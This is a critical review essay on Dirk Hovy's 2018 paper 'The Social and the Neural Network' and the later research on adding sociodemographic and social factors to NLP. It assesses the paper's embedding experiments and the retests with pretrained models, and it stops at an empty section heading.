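# Dirk Hovy's "The Social and the Neural Network" (2018) and the case for language technology that takes account of people

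## The argument of the 2018 paper and its later versions

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language, such as translation programs, spellcheckers and chatbots. In his short position paper *The Social and the Neural Network* (2018), Dirk Hovy argued that NLP had come to treat language as information and had neglected the people who use it. He proposed giving NLP systems data about speakers and writers, and using neural networks to learn from those data.

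Hovy came to the subject from linguistics. His curriculum vitae lists a degree in German and English linguistics at Marburg, where he also worked on digitising dialect maps, then a doctorate at the University of Southern California and several years in Copenhagen. In 2018 he moved to Bocconi University in Milan. That June he gave a keynote talk at PEOPLES, a workshop in New Orleans on opinions, personality and emotions in social media, and the paper accompanied the talk. In the preface to the proceedings, *Computational Modeling of PEople's Opinions, PersonaLity, and Emotions in Social media* (2018), the organisers say they chose 14 of 25 submissions on their reviewers' advice and separately invited both keynote speakers to write position papers, so Hovy's paper presents an argument with some illustrations.

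### Rules, statistics and neural networks

Until the 1990s, people who built NLP systems mostly wrote rules by hand, drawing on linguistic theory. Then statistical models took over. The simplest kind has the form y = wᵀx, where x is a list of numbers that describe a text (for example, how often each word occurs), w is a list of weights, and y is the weighted sum. A program that judges whether a review is favourable might learn from thousands of rated reviews to give "excellent" a positive weight and "refund" a negative one.

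A neural network passes its numbers through several layers of such sums with a non-linear step in between, so that the effect of one word can depend on the others. Neural networks also made word vectors common. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and the network learns these lists so that words from similar contexts ("great", "fantastic") have similar ones. A pretrained language model first learns to predict words in a very large body of text, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. It gives a word a different vector in each sentence, whereas Hovy worked with the older kind of vector. BERT, the best-known pretrained model of the first generation, appeared four months after the workshop.

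### The argument

Hovy begins with economics. He says that until the 1970s economists assumed people decide in their own interest and with full information, an assumption that let them describe people, firms and markets with linear models. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman then showed by experiment that people often decide against their own interest and rely on rules of thumb. The linear models remained useful abstractions, but economists had discovered that their subject was about people, and behavioural economics grew out of that discovery.

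In Hovy's view, NLP had not yet made this discovery. Linear models beat hand-written rules at extracting information from text, so researchers moved towards tasks that such models could solve and away from the rest. Hovy calls this "streetlamp science", after the person who looks for lost keys under the streetlamp rather than where they dropped them.

Hovy argues that language technology had neglected the social side of language. People talk to persuade, to entertain and to establish status, and the way they talk also marks them as members of groups. Teenagers do this conspicuously when they invent words to set themselves apart from their parents, but most other people do it without noticing. Their language reveals sociodemographic attributes, such as gender, region, class or occupation, which place a person in a social group. As evidence, Hovy cites several studies in which programs guessed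 such attributes from text alone. If a program can do that better than chance, the text must contain some information about the group.

Hovy argues that neglecting all this had two harmful effects. Researchers left aside applications that are hard to model without it, such as dialogue and chat, his main examples. The tools they did build were biased, because a tool that learns from the writing of some groups can work badly on the writing of others.

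The title makes it easy to mistake the target. Hovy does not blame neural networks for making NLP less human. He blames the data that researchers happened to have and the limits of the older statistical models, and he presents neural networks as the way out, because they are more expressive and because data sets with information about authors had become plentiful. His agenda has two parts. Researchers should find out which sociodemographic attributes affect the accuracy and the bias of NLP models, and should then build models that use those attributes to "improve performance while preventing bias". He names four instruments:

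- Representation learning. The network learns a vector for a label such as "female" or "aged 60" in the same space as the word vectors, so that a researcher can compare groups with words.
- Multi-task learning. One network learns the main task and also learns to guess an attribute of the author, in the hope that the second skill helps the first.
- Attention. This mechanism lets a network learn how much weight to give each of its inputs, and Yi Yang and Jacob Eisenstein had used it to bring in an author's social connections.
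- Adversarial training. Here the network incurs a penalty if a second model can recover, say, the author's gender from its internal representation.

In the paper, Hovy reports experiments only on representation learning. He cites earlier results for multi-task learning and attention, and suggests that adversarial training might counter bias.

Two of these methods, multi-task learning and adversarial training, train the network toward opposite goals, which Hovy does not discuss. If L_task is the network's error on its main task and L_attr is its error in guessing an attribute of the author, such as gender, multi-task learning minimizes L_task + λL_attr, where λ sets how much the guessing counts. This trains the network to encode gender. Adversarial training instead minimizes L_task − λL_attr, which trains the network to hide it. Each may be right for some purpose, but a developer who wants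 accuracy and fairness from the same model has to choose between them, and Hovy's agenda gives no rule for choosing.

### Testing the comparison with economics

Hovy's history of economics is too short, because Herbert Simon attacked the same assumption about two decades before Tversky and Kahneman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 proposal to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have. Historians of the subject, such as Sent (2004) in *Behavioral economics*, therefore distinguish an old behavioural economics from a new one. Hovy's citation is also slightly off, because the 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman that he credits with the break is about how people judge frequency and probability. Their theory of economic choice, prospect theory, followed in 1979.

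These slips do little harm to the argument, and the fuller history might even support it better. Simon's case shows that researchers can hear a sound objection and still carry on as before for years. Something similar happened in NLP. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey by Dong Nguyen and three colleagues, had already urged NLP researchers to learn from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies across society, and had suggested that doing so might improve their systems. Its evidence included Hovy's own earlier experiments.

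The linear model is a weaker link between economics and NLP. An economist can fit a weighted sum to the behaviour of irrational people as easily as to that of rational ones, so using a linear model does not require assuming that people are rational. A linear model in NLP can also take account of the author. If the input x includes the author's age and the product of age with each word count, the weight of a word varies with age. Hovy cites Svitlana Volkova and colleagues, who in 2013 used sociodemographic attributes as ordinary input features. Neural networks make this more convenient and flexible, but it was possible without them.

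The comparison makes NLP's neglect of people believable, because researchers tend to keep a simplification that has been productive. It does not show that adding group labels such as "female, 60" will improve a model. The parallel fails here because Tversky and Kahneman documented errors that people in general make, whereas Hovy's remedy relies on differences between groups.

Hovy's own premise limits how much a group label can help, because if a text reveals its author's group, a model that reads the text already has some of the label's information. A label G can help an ideal model predict an answer Y from a text X only if I(Y; G | X) > 0, meaning that the group must provide information about the answer that the text does not. Suppose that teenagers write "sick" as praise and pensioners write it to mean ill. In a three-word review, the label could show which meaning is intended. In a long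 review full of teenage slang, it would add almost nothing. A real model with little training data may still gain, because the label spares it from having to learn the connection between text and group, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

### From groups to persons and situations

Flek (2020), in *Returning the N to NLP*, names Hovy's paper as one of three works that the proposal builds on. Like Hovy, Flek says that the statistical tools of the 1990s served "standard English" and an anonymous user, usually with one model per language. Flek adds that researchers in information retrieval accepted early on that two people may type the same query and want different things, and that by the 2000s search engines were using browsing history and even e-mail to tailor their results. Search and recommendation systems also used statistical methods, but they adapted to users once they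 had records of what users did. This suggests that, of the two causes Hovy gives, the missing data look more important than the models.

Flek's main change is to move from the group to the individual, and then to the same individual in different settings. In the simplest form of personalisation, users tell the system about themselves. In the second, the system infers their traits from what they write. In the third, which Flek favours, the system also tracks the setting, because the same person may use emotional language with friends and avoid it at work. The system could hold different vectors for one user in different settings, just as a pretrained language model gives a word different vectors in different sentences. Flek also wants NLP researchers to stop scoring systems against a single correct answer. When they study sarcasm, they should decide whether they are asking what the author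 meant or how readers took it, and in the second case, which readers.

Flek remarked that researchers tend to report personalisation when it has worked, so nobody had yet identified the tasks for which it is useless or harmful. This tendency matters for everything published on the subject.

In *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, Hovy and Yang (2021) repeat the comparison with economics, including the 1973 citation, and refer to the 2018 paper and to Flek "for similar points". They broaden the idea of the social by replacing demographics with seven social factors drawn from two sources in linguistics. One is systemic functional linguistics, which studies what language does in social settings. The other is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people normally expect each other to be truthful, say as much as the occasion requires, be relevant and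 be clear. Grice called these expectations maxims.

Speakers can break a maxim on purpose, for instance to be sarcastic. Hovy and Yang give the example "Take your time, I love waiting for you." A message like this from one old friend to another who is late for the cinema illustrates the seven factors.

| Social factor | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Age, dialect, personality, style | The sender has a habit of dry jokes |
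| Receiver | Who reads the message and what they know | The late friend knows when the film starts |
| Social relation | Friendship, rank, rivalry | Between old friends a jab is safe; sent to a manager, the same words could cause trouble |
| Context | Occasion, medium, topic | It is ten minutes past the start of the film |
| Social norms | What people expect of each other | Lateness calls for an apology, but open scolding would seem harsh |
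| Culture and ideology | Wider customs and values | Some cultures hear teasing as affection, others as rudeness |
| Communicative goal | What the sender wants to achieve | To complain without starting a quarrel |

The friend notices that the message is almost certainly untrue, assumes that the sender still means something by it, and works out the complaint. Grice called this kind of inference conversational implicature. A system that treats every message as sincere will classify this one as friendly because it contains the words "love" and "take your time". Hovy and Yang say that the conversational agents of their day behaved this way.

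Knowing that the sender is a woman of 34 would hardly help such a system. Most of what Hovy meant by demographics in 2018 belongs under a single factor, the speaker. Several of the other factors describe a relationship or a moment, which can change from one message to the next, so a developer cannot assign them permanently to an author. This makes the 2021 proposal more convincing as an account of language but much harder to carry out. Hovy and Yang acknowledge that social context mostly lies outside the text, that data on people's attributes and contacts are sensitive even after anonymisation, and that the field lacked measures of whether a model had learned a social factor or had merely scored better.

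The 2018 paper presented neural networks as an opportunity, but by 2021 the attitude to them had shifted. Hovy and Yang count the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-3 among systems that process what someone says without taking into account who says it and why. They add that the apparent success of neural networks at learning from text alone had reinforced the habit of using only text.

They also claim that all existing approaches that include social factors show substantial improvements. This is weak evidence given Flek's remark about unreported failures, since position papers naturally cite successes. Their chart of rising interest in the subject also calls for caution, because it counts papers in the relevant tracks of ACL, the field's main annual conference, which itself grew over the same decade.

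### Speakers who make social meaning

Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021) approach the problem from sociolinguistics in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, a paper from the same conference. They cite Hovy's 2018 paper as one of two recent calls to consider the social nature of language when building word vectors. They say the field still lacks the concept of social meaning, which is what the choice of form conveys about the speaker's background and identity. "I'm not coming, pal" and "I ain't comin', bruv" report the same fact, so they have the same referential meaning, but they differ in social meaning.

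Their central example is William Labov's study of Martha's Vineyard, an island off the north-east coast of the United States. Labov found that local fishermen who opposed the growth of tourism pronounced the vowels in "right" and "house" in a more centralised way, while islanders who looked to the mainland used a more standard American pronunciation. A region label would be the same for both groups, so it would hide the difference that mattered to them.

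Social meaning also depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. Listeners in the United States tend to hear "coming" as urban and "comin'" as Southern. When experimenters introduced a speaker as a professor, the "coming" pronunciation made the speaker seem knowledgeable. When they introduced the same speaker as an experienced professional, "comin'" did. A fixed table matching forms to groups could not reproduce this. *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation*, a volume on the theory behind such work, describes the approach as a "third wave" in which speakers use variation to take stances and construct identity.

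This is a problem for Hovy's method more than for what he writes about language and groups. He too says that people use language to mark membership, and the teenagers he describes are plainly doing something deliberate. But his method fixes a person's group label beforehand and then looks for the words that go with it. Nguyen and colleagues would prefer local social meanings to emerge from the data, and warn against "imposing static social attributes onto people". Flek had similarly asked, a year earlier, for models that treat demographic variables as fluid.

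Still, the objection limits what a label can mean more than what it can predict. If older reviewers use "telephone" more often than younger ones, an age label is useful whatever each reviewer's reasons for using the word. A model that relies on it will make mistakes about people who do not talk like their group, and it cannot explain why anyone talks as they do. The alternative also has problems. Nguyen and colleagues concede that NLP had no data sets for testing whether a model captures social meaning, and they expected a full solution to take years.

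### Social awareness

Yang, Hovy and two colleagues (2024) first posted the most recent version in May 2024 as *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies*. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published the revised text a year later as *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). It traces many problems of current language models to a lack of "social awareness", which has three layers: the social factors set out in 2021; interaction, or how people and systems deal with each other; and implication, which covers the systems' effects on society, from stereotypes to jobs. The third layer extends the subject well beyond the 2018 agenda, which dealt with models and their users.

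The authors distinguish social awareness from personalisation, citing Flek as an example of the latter. They say that personalisation adapts a system to one individual, while social awareness takes account of larger groups and cultures. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because Flek's preferred form of personalisation depends on the social setting.

Yang and colleagues drop economics and use Moravec's paradox instead, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. They write that artificial intelligence split into subfields, which turned to tasks that were easier to solve. This repeats the streetlamp charge without using the image. They also add a comparison with linguistics, where researchers long studied language apart from everything else about its speakers until sociolinguists and others brought the speakers back. This serves the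 argument better than economics did, because linguistics regained the kind of information that Hovy wanted to return to NLP.

The position on group labels has softened. The authors call stereotypes crude and potentially harmful, but allow that a category can serve as a first guess if the system revises it as it learns about the person. This answers part of the sociolinguistic objection, and they cite Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve. They also hold that large language models are not yet socially aware, partly because a model that answers a psychological test is producing likely words and lacks the inner workings that the test measures in people. This argument concerns how the models of 2024 work, and it leaves open how well a model might behave in social situations.

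The 2025 paper cites Hovy and Yang but not the 2018 paper. Three of its authors were involved in 2018, however. Hovy wrote the paper, Barbara Plank helped to organise the workshop, and David Jurgens sat on the workshop's programme committee. *Large Human Language Models* (2023), which argues for language models that include the human author, cites both the 2018 and the 2021 papers. Plank also co-wrote *Variation is the Norm*, a 2026 conference poster by Lutgen, Plum and colleagues that again calls for combining the social side of language with the technical side of modelling.

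*APRiL* (2026), a test of social awareness for Chinese language models, describes each scene by the participants, their relationships, the setting, the power relations and what each person may believe or want. It took this format from an earlier benchmark for bias. The format resembles Hovy and Yang's list, but the likeness alone is no evidence that the idea came from Hovy.

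## Exploratory evidence: the paper's experiments with groups and regions

Hovy illustrates his agenda with a data set of customer reviews and another of British tweets. He learns group vectors from both with paragraph2vec (also called doc2vec), which Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* to represent whole texts as vectors.

### Labels and words in one space

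In the standard method, every document has its own identifier, and the program learns a vector for that identifier by using it to predict the document's words. Hovy adds labels that many documents share. One of his sample reviews, "I had a lovely experience with them", has the labels F, 60 and ID00014. During training, the program adjusts each label's vector so that it predicts words such as "lovely" a little better. After many reviews, the vector for F reflects the vocabulary of all reviews with that label.

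Paragraph2vec has two versions. Hovy does not name the one he used, but his settings match those that Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, found best for the simpler version, which ignores word order. For a label with vector v and a word w from one of its texts, this version tries to increase

log σ(u_w · v) + Σ log σ(−u_n · v)

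Here u_w is a second vector for w, used when w is the word being predicted, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sum runs over a few random words n (Hovy uses five). The first term moves v towards the vectors of words that occur under the label, and the second moves it away from those of words in general, so v comes to reflect the words that are unusually common in the group. The same task trains the word vectors, with one word as the input and its neighbours as the targets, so words and labels share one space.

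Hovy compares two vectors a and b using cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The "nearest" words to a label are those with the highest cosine similarity to it.

Texts with some labels missing are still useful because of how gensim, the software Hovy used, handles labels. According to a post on its user forum, *doc2vec infer one vector for multiple documents*, gensim behaves roughly as if it joined all the texts that share a label and trained on the result. A review by a woman who gives no age is therefore added to the texts labeled F, but not to those for any age group.

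The same mechanism can mix up the effects of age and gender. In the simpler version, the program trains each label separately, so it does not hold gender constant when it learns the vector for an age. If most reviewers in their sixties were men, the vector for 60 would shift towards men's vocabulary. *Computational Sociolinguistics* warns that studying age without gender, or gender without age, can mislead for this reason.

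### The review experiment

The reviews come from Trustpilot, a Danish website where customers rate companies. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard had proposed such sites as a source for sociolinguistics in *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* (2015). Traditional studies use small samples, which can lead to exaggerated or false conclusions, and most social media offer little reliable information about authors.

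Trustpilot offers more, but its coverage is uneven. In *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) count 1.42 million British users, with a gender for 62% of them and an age for only 7%. They also inferred missing genders from first names when at least 95% of the known users of a name had the same gender. On average this doubled the number of users with a gender, so the label F often means that the author has a typically female first name. According to the data statement in *You Are What You Write* (2022), the reviews date from 2008 to 2015, mostly concern products and retail services, and come without explicit information about income or class.

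From this collection Hovy took slightly over 2 million English reviews. He removed function words (words such as "the" and "of"), reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and joined common phrases into single items. The labels were seven age decades and two genders, and each vector had 300 dimensions. These are some of the nearest words:

| Label | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| Aged 10–19 | yesstyle, cd key, game, cjs cd keys, cjs |
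| Aged 50–59 | sort, advise, fault, realise, problem |
| Aged 60–69 | telephone, problem, firm, certainly, sort |
| Female | brilliant, lovely, fab, really pleased, delighted |
| Male | fault, sort, round, good, first class |

Hovy then does arithmetic with the vectors. He starts from the vector for "great", subtracts the one for MALE, adds the one for FEMALE, and looks for the words nearest to the result. If all the vectors have length 1, this amounts to ranking each word w by

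cos(w, great) − cos(w, MALE) + cos(w, FEMALE)

A word ranks high if it is similar to "great" and closer to the female label than to the male one. The top ten are "fab", "fabulous", "lovely", "love", "wonderful", "really pleased", "fantastic", "brilliant", "amazing" and "thrill". Reversing the signs of the two labels gives "guy", "decent", "good", "top notch", "couple", "new", "well", "gear", "get good" and "awesome".

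Most of the words in the female list could have been found without the arithmetic, although the list looks convincing. "Love", "fantastic" and "amazing" were already among the ten words nearest to "great", and "fab", "lovely", "really pleased" and "brilliant" were among the five nearest to the female label. Only "fabulous", "wonderful" and "thrill" are new. The male list includes "decent", "top notch" and "awesome", which a man might well write instead of "great", but also "guy", "couple" and "gear", which are not words of praise. Hovy describes the lists as words that women and men use "with or for" "great". This description covers both substitutes for "great" and words used alongside it, which makes the result harder to interpret.

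It is also unclear how much of this is about ways of speaking. The words nearest to the teenage label are mostly the names of shops and the things they sell. When Hovy sorted all the word vectors into ten clusters, he got groups he could name "trophies", "mobile phones", "cars", "glasses" and "travel". We should expect this from the method, since Le and Mikolov themselves describe a text's vector as a memory of its topic. A group's vector will therefore reflect, among other things, what the group buys.

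*Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015), an earlier study of Trustpilot, found that men most often reviewed computer and accessory companies, while women most often reviewed pet companies. Men also gave somewhat fewer positive ratings. "Lovely" might be near the female label because women use that word for an experience that a man would call "good", or because they were reviewing different purchases and liked them more. The 2018 experiment cannot separate these explanations. Comparing reviews with the same star rating in the same product category would have helped.

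The age labels are hard to interpret for other reasons too. "Problem" and "fault" are near the labels for older people, but this may not mean that older people complain more. In the 2015 study, people over 45 gave more positive ratings than people under 35. Standard lists of function words include "no" and "not", so Hovy's preparation of the text may have turned "no problem" into "problem" and "cannot fault them" into "fault". The label for people in their fifties may partly reflect where they live, because "realise", which is near it, is a British spelling and the reviews seem to include American ones.

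Hovy presents these results as qualitative and gives no accuracy score, baseline or significance test. Johannsen and colleagues provide some better support for the gender difference. They identified the most significant adjectives for each gender in reviews from eleven countries, and found that words like "fantastic" and "wonderful" were typical of women in six countries, while words like "cheap" and "inexpensive" were typical of men in five. This makes it less likely that "fab" and "fantastic" are accidents of one training run. Topic could still explain part of the difference, because the data come from the same website and the researchers acknowledge that subject matter affects word choice.

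### The Twitter experiment

The second experiment uses region instead of age and gender. Hovy used tweets and profile texts from 118,000 users in the United Kingdom, labeled only with each user's NUTS2 region, a statistical unit about the size of a county.

Hovy prints the three nearest words for each of 37 regions, and most are the names of places or football clubs. The region around Liverpool gets "liverpool", "everton" and "lfc". He notes an exception in Scotland, where "wee", "aye" and "nae" appear, though he calls them Gaelic and they are Scots. Other dialect words are "mam" in the north-east of England and "reyt" (a spelling of "right") around Sheffield. Only about half a dozen of the 111 words are dialect.

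Hovy next looks for larger dialect areas with agglomerative clustering. This procedure starts with every region in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the pair of clusters that is cheapest to merge, until it reaches the number of clusters the researcher asked for. Under Ward's rule, which Hovy used, the cost of merging clusters A and B is

(n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) · |m_A − m_B|²

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of regions in each cluster and m_A and m_B are their average vectors. The rule prefers merges that add little variation within clusters.

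Clustering the region vectors alone gave a poor map. One large area covered most of the country, with small ones scattered about, and with 5 and 10 clusters some areas were in separate pieces. Hovy then added an adjacency constraint, a table of which regions border each other, so that only neighbours could merge. This produced larger areas, none of them in separate pieces.

His last step was retrofitting. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, invented it to pull the vectors of related words together after training, using a dictionary of synonyms or a similar resource. Hovy's "dictionary" lists the neighbours of each region. Hovy and Purschke (2018), in *Capturing Regional Variation with Distributed Place Representations and Geographic Retrofitting*, give the update as

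ĉ_i = αc_i + β (Σ_j ĉ_j) / N

where c_i is the original vector of place i, ĉ_i is its new vector, and the sum runs over the N places linked to it. The weights α and β balance language against geography. The program repeats the update for every place until the vectors settle, which took about ten rounds in the work of Faruqui and colleagues.

In an invented example, three regions all border each other, their vectors have only two numbers, and α = β = 0.5. Region A starts at (8, 2), B at (4, 6) and C at (2, 4). The average of B and C is (3, 5), so the first update moves A to 0.5 · (8, 2) + 0.5 · (3, 5) = (5.5, 3.5). B and C then move in turn, which changes the average for A, and the updates repeat until the vectors settle at (6, 3.2) for A, (4.4, 4.8) for B and (3.6, 4) for C. The distances between them are then 40% of what they were, and the average of all three is unchanged.

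Hovy again obtained large continuous areas with retrofitted vectors. Also adding the adjacency constraint changed nothing because, he says, the vectors already contained that information.

The maps look more like dialect maps at each step, but this is weak evidence about dialect. If only neighbouring regions can merge, every cluster will be in one piece, even if the vectors are shuffled at random among the regions. Retrofitting does not guarantee connected clusters, but it strongly favours them. Agreement between the boundaries and something outside the data would count as evidence, but the paper makes no such comparison.

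### A test against a German dialect map

Hovy and Purschke made that comparison for German a few months later. Their data came from Jodel, an app on which anonymous, mostly young users chat with others within ten kilometres. Between April and June 2017 they collected 16.8 million posts in 2.3 million threads from 408 cities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They labelled each thread with its city and trained paragraph2vec much as before.

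They also removed the names of cities, people and organisations before training. This answers much of the objection about football clubs, though other local topics might have remained in the text. The seven words nearest to Vienna were all Austrian dialect. The words nearest to the centre of a Swiss cluster included "esch" and "ond", dialect forms of "ist" (is) and "und" (and).

Hovy and Purschke compared clusters of German cities with a map by the linguist Alfred Lameli, which divides the country into 14 dialect areas using nineteenth-century data. They measured the match with the V-score, V = 2hc / (h + c), which is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (h) and completeness (c). Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains cities from only one dialect area. Completeness is high when the cities of a dialect area all fall into one cluster. A good score requires both because either is easy to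 achieve alone. A separate cluster for each city gives perfect homogeneity, and one cluster for the whole country gives perfect completeness.

The baseline ignores language and simply puts each city in a group with the others in its NUTS2 region.

| Method | Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors, no geography (best result) | 9 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
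| Original vectors, nearby cities merge first (best result) | 11 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Retrofitted vectors, nearby cities merge first (best result) | 16 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The same method with 14 clusters | 14 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Baseline: NUTS2 regions | One per region | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The best result beats the baseline by 0.03, which is weak evidence that the method is better. Hovy and Purschke tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20, scored each against the same map, and report the best. With 14 clusters, the number of areas on Lameli's map, the method only equals the baseline. They report no significance test for the difference.

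More seriously, the retrofitting used the same NUTS2 regions as the baseline. Hovy and Purschke linked every city to all the others in its region, so retrofitting draws each one towards the regional average, as in the invented example. *Increasing In-Class Similarity by Retrofitting Embeddings with Demographic Information* (Hovy and Fornaciari, 2018) defines β as 1 − α. If the same definition applies here, the differences within a region of n cities shrink to α / (1 + β/(n − 1)) of their original size. With a very small α, the cities in a region would almost coincide, and the clustering could do little more than join whole regions. Lameli's areas also follow NUTS2 boundaries, apart from some overlaps, so retrofitting supplied information about where the boundaries on the reference map could lie. Without retrofitting, the best clustering scored 0.72, below the baseline.

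The baseline's completeness is low because Germany has 39 NUTS2 regions by Hovy and Purschke's count, far more than the 14 dialect areas. A fairer baseline would have merged those regions into 16 larger areas by distance alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.77 comes from language.

The less prominent score of 0.70 may be the best evidence in the table. It comes from k-means, a clustering method that here used only the city vectors, with place names filtered out and no geographic data. Random clusters would score far lower, so the words young people used in chat in 2017 still carried a good deal of information about dialect areas drawn from nineteenth-century data.

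Hovy and Purschke also trained a classifier to predict which of 100 cities a thread came from, and tested it on 5,000 threads from a sample collected two months later. With paragraph2vec vectors, it was right 26% of the time and had a median error of 145 km. With word counts, it was right 21% of the time and had a median error of 156 km. Always choosing the most frequent city was right 3% of the time and had a median error of 269 km. The paragraph2vec result was slightly worse than those of the best specialised systems, which typically had a median error of about 100 km, but Hovy and Purschke had removed the place names that help most with this task.

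This test involves no retrofitting and has proper baselines, so it is the firmest result in the two papers. However, it involves predicting place from text, whereas Hovy's practical proposal is to use what a developer already knows about the author in the hope of improving a different task, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

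## Controlled experiments: does information about a person improve predictions?

Researchers test Hovy's promise of better accuracy by building two versions of a system that differ only in whether they use information about the author, then comparing their scores on new texts. In 2018 Hovy cited five such studies, published between 2013 and 2017, and all five reported some improvement.

Most of the scores below are F1 scores. Suppose a program has to find negative reviews. Its precision P is the share of flagged reviews that are negative, and its recall R is the share of negative reviews that it flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). If a program flags 50 reviews, 40 of them negative, and misses 40 other negative reviews, it has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of about 0.62, or 62 on a 100-point scale. With several classes, researchers compute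 a score for each class and average the scores.

### The evidence in 2018

In 2015 Hovy had tested the idea on Trustpilot reviews with three tasks. The first was sentiment analysis, which meant recognising whether a review came with one, three or five stars. The second was to choose the review's topic from five product categories. The third was to guess the author's age group (under 35 or over 45) with the help of their gender, or vice versa. The reviews were in Danish, French, German, British English and American English, which the paper counts as five languages.

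For each group, women and men, Hovy learned word vectors from that group's reviews alone and trained a separate classifier, which he then used only on reviews by that group. The comparison system used one classifier for everyone, with word vectors learned from an equally large mixture of both groups' reviews. Hovy also used equal numbers of reviews from the three sentiment classes, so that knowing the group could not improve predictions just because women gave higher ratings.

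These are the average F1 scores over the five countries:

| Task | Gender ignored | Gender used | Age ignored | Age used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 55.89 | 56.44 |
| Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 53.22 | 53.26 |
| The author's other attribute | 59.15 | 59.53 | 57.05 | 57.59 |

The gains range from 0.04 to 0.55 points. The group-specific system won 23 of the 30 separate comparisons, which would be unlikely if the labels didn't help, although the comparisons share data and so are not independent. Eight of the wins and one of the losses were statistically significant. That loss was on German topics, where using age lowered the score from 56.91 to 55.41.

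A developer would hardly notice a difference of half a point. Hovy also learned the mixed vectors from only half of each group's reviews, to keep the amounts of text equal. A developer who ignores gender can use all the reviews, and twice as much text might well improve the results by more than half a point.

The other four studies used different tasks and methods, and some of their gains were larger. Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, used gender to classify the sentiment of tweets in English, Spanish and Russian. Scores rose by a relative 0.5% to 5%, but only after they added counts of words whose sentiment depends on gender, such as "weakness", which women more often used positively ("Chocolate is my weakness!"). Lynn, Son and colleagues (2017), in *Human Centered NLP with User-Factor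 Adaptation*, used age, gender and personality and found significant gains on three of five tasks, including up to 3.4 points for detecting sarcasm, but not on sentiment analysis. Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, trained a network to predict Twitter users' gender as well as their mental health conditions, but adding gender made no significant difference for most conditions. Yang and Eisenstein (2015), in *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention*, gained 2–3% by using authors' positions in a social network, which they chose partly because most data sets lack age and gender.

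### A retest with pretrained models

All five studies came before BERT, and group labels might add less to a pretrained model. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, including Hovy, examined this on the same Trustpilot reviews in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification* (2023).

Hung and colleagues took a multilingual version of BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, and trained it further on reviews to fill in hidden words and, at the same time, guess the author's gender or age group. This is the multi-task learning that Hovy had recommended in 2018. They then trained the adapted model for sentiment and topic classification in the usual way.

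Adapting the model to gender raised the average sentiment score from 67.0 to 68.6, which at first seemed to support Hovy. But the adapted model had also been trained on extra reviews, which could help it classify reviews regardless of who wrote them. Hung and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same reviews using only the hidden-word task. This control matters most because it differs from the adapted model only in that it was trained without group labels.

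They also repeated the experiment with models pretrained on a single language. The multilingual model had to divide its capacity among 104 languages, so it might have gained simply from more practice in Danish or German. The table gives average sentiment scores on test sets with equal numbers from each group:

| Label and starting model | No further training | Reviews only | Reviews plus label |
|---|---|---|---|
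| Gender, multilingual | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Gender, single-language | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Age, multilingual | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Age, single-language | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

With the multilingual model, 1.0 of the 1.6 points came from reviews alone. With single-language models, the total gain was only 0.7 points, and the 0.5 points from the gender label were not statistically significant. The age label added nothing in one case and lowered the score by 1.1 points in the other. On topics, neither label changed the average by more than about half a point.

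Hung and colleagues concluded that group labels had a negligible effect, and that most of the original gain came from further training on the languages and on reviews. However, they also inferred, from the scores and a meta-regression together, that adapting a model to gender generally helps and adapting it to age does not. The meta-regression is a linear model that uses features of the experiment, such as the country, the training method and the source of the extra text, to predict how much further training changes a score. For gender, leaving out the training method reduced the accuracy of the predictions more than leaving out any other feature did. For age, other features mattered at least as much. But one of the methods was training on reviews without labels, so the method could matter even if gender did not.

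The retest weakens the 2015 result less than its conclusion suggests. The gender label improved the single-language models by 0.5 points and the multilingual one by 0.6, both close to the gains of 2015. The benefit of extra training on reviews mostly disappeared, but that benefit could not have produced the 2015 gains, because Hovy's comparison system was also trained on reviews. Both studies therefore point to a gender effect of around half a point or less, which is hard to tell from chance.

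The retest is also weak evidence about what happens when a system is told who the author is. In 2015 Hovy used the author's group to choose a classifier for each review. The adapted model of 2023 received only the text, so it had no label to help it interpret an ambiguous "sick" in a three-word review. It is also unclear whether the training taught the model much about age. On the reviews from the sentiment task, the model trained to predict age groups scored 60.0 at predicting them, while the model trained on reviews alone scored 62.5. The failure may therefore be due to this way of teaching a model about groups.

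### From group labels to an author's earlier texts

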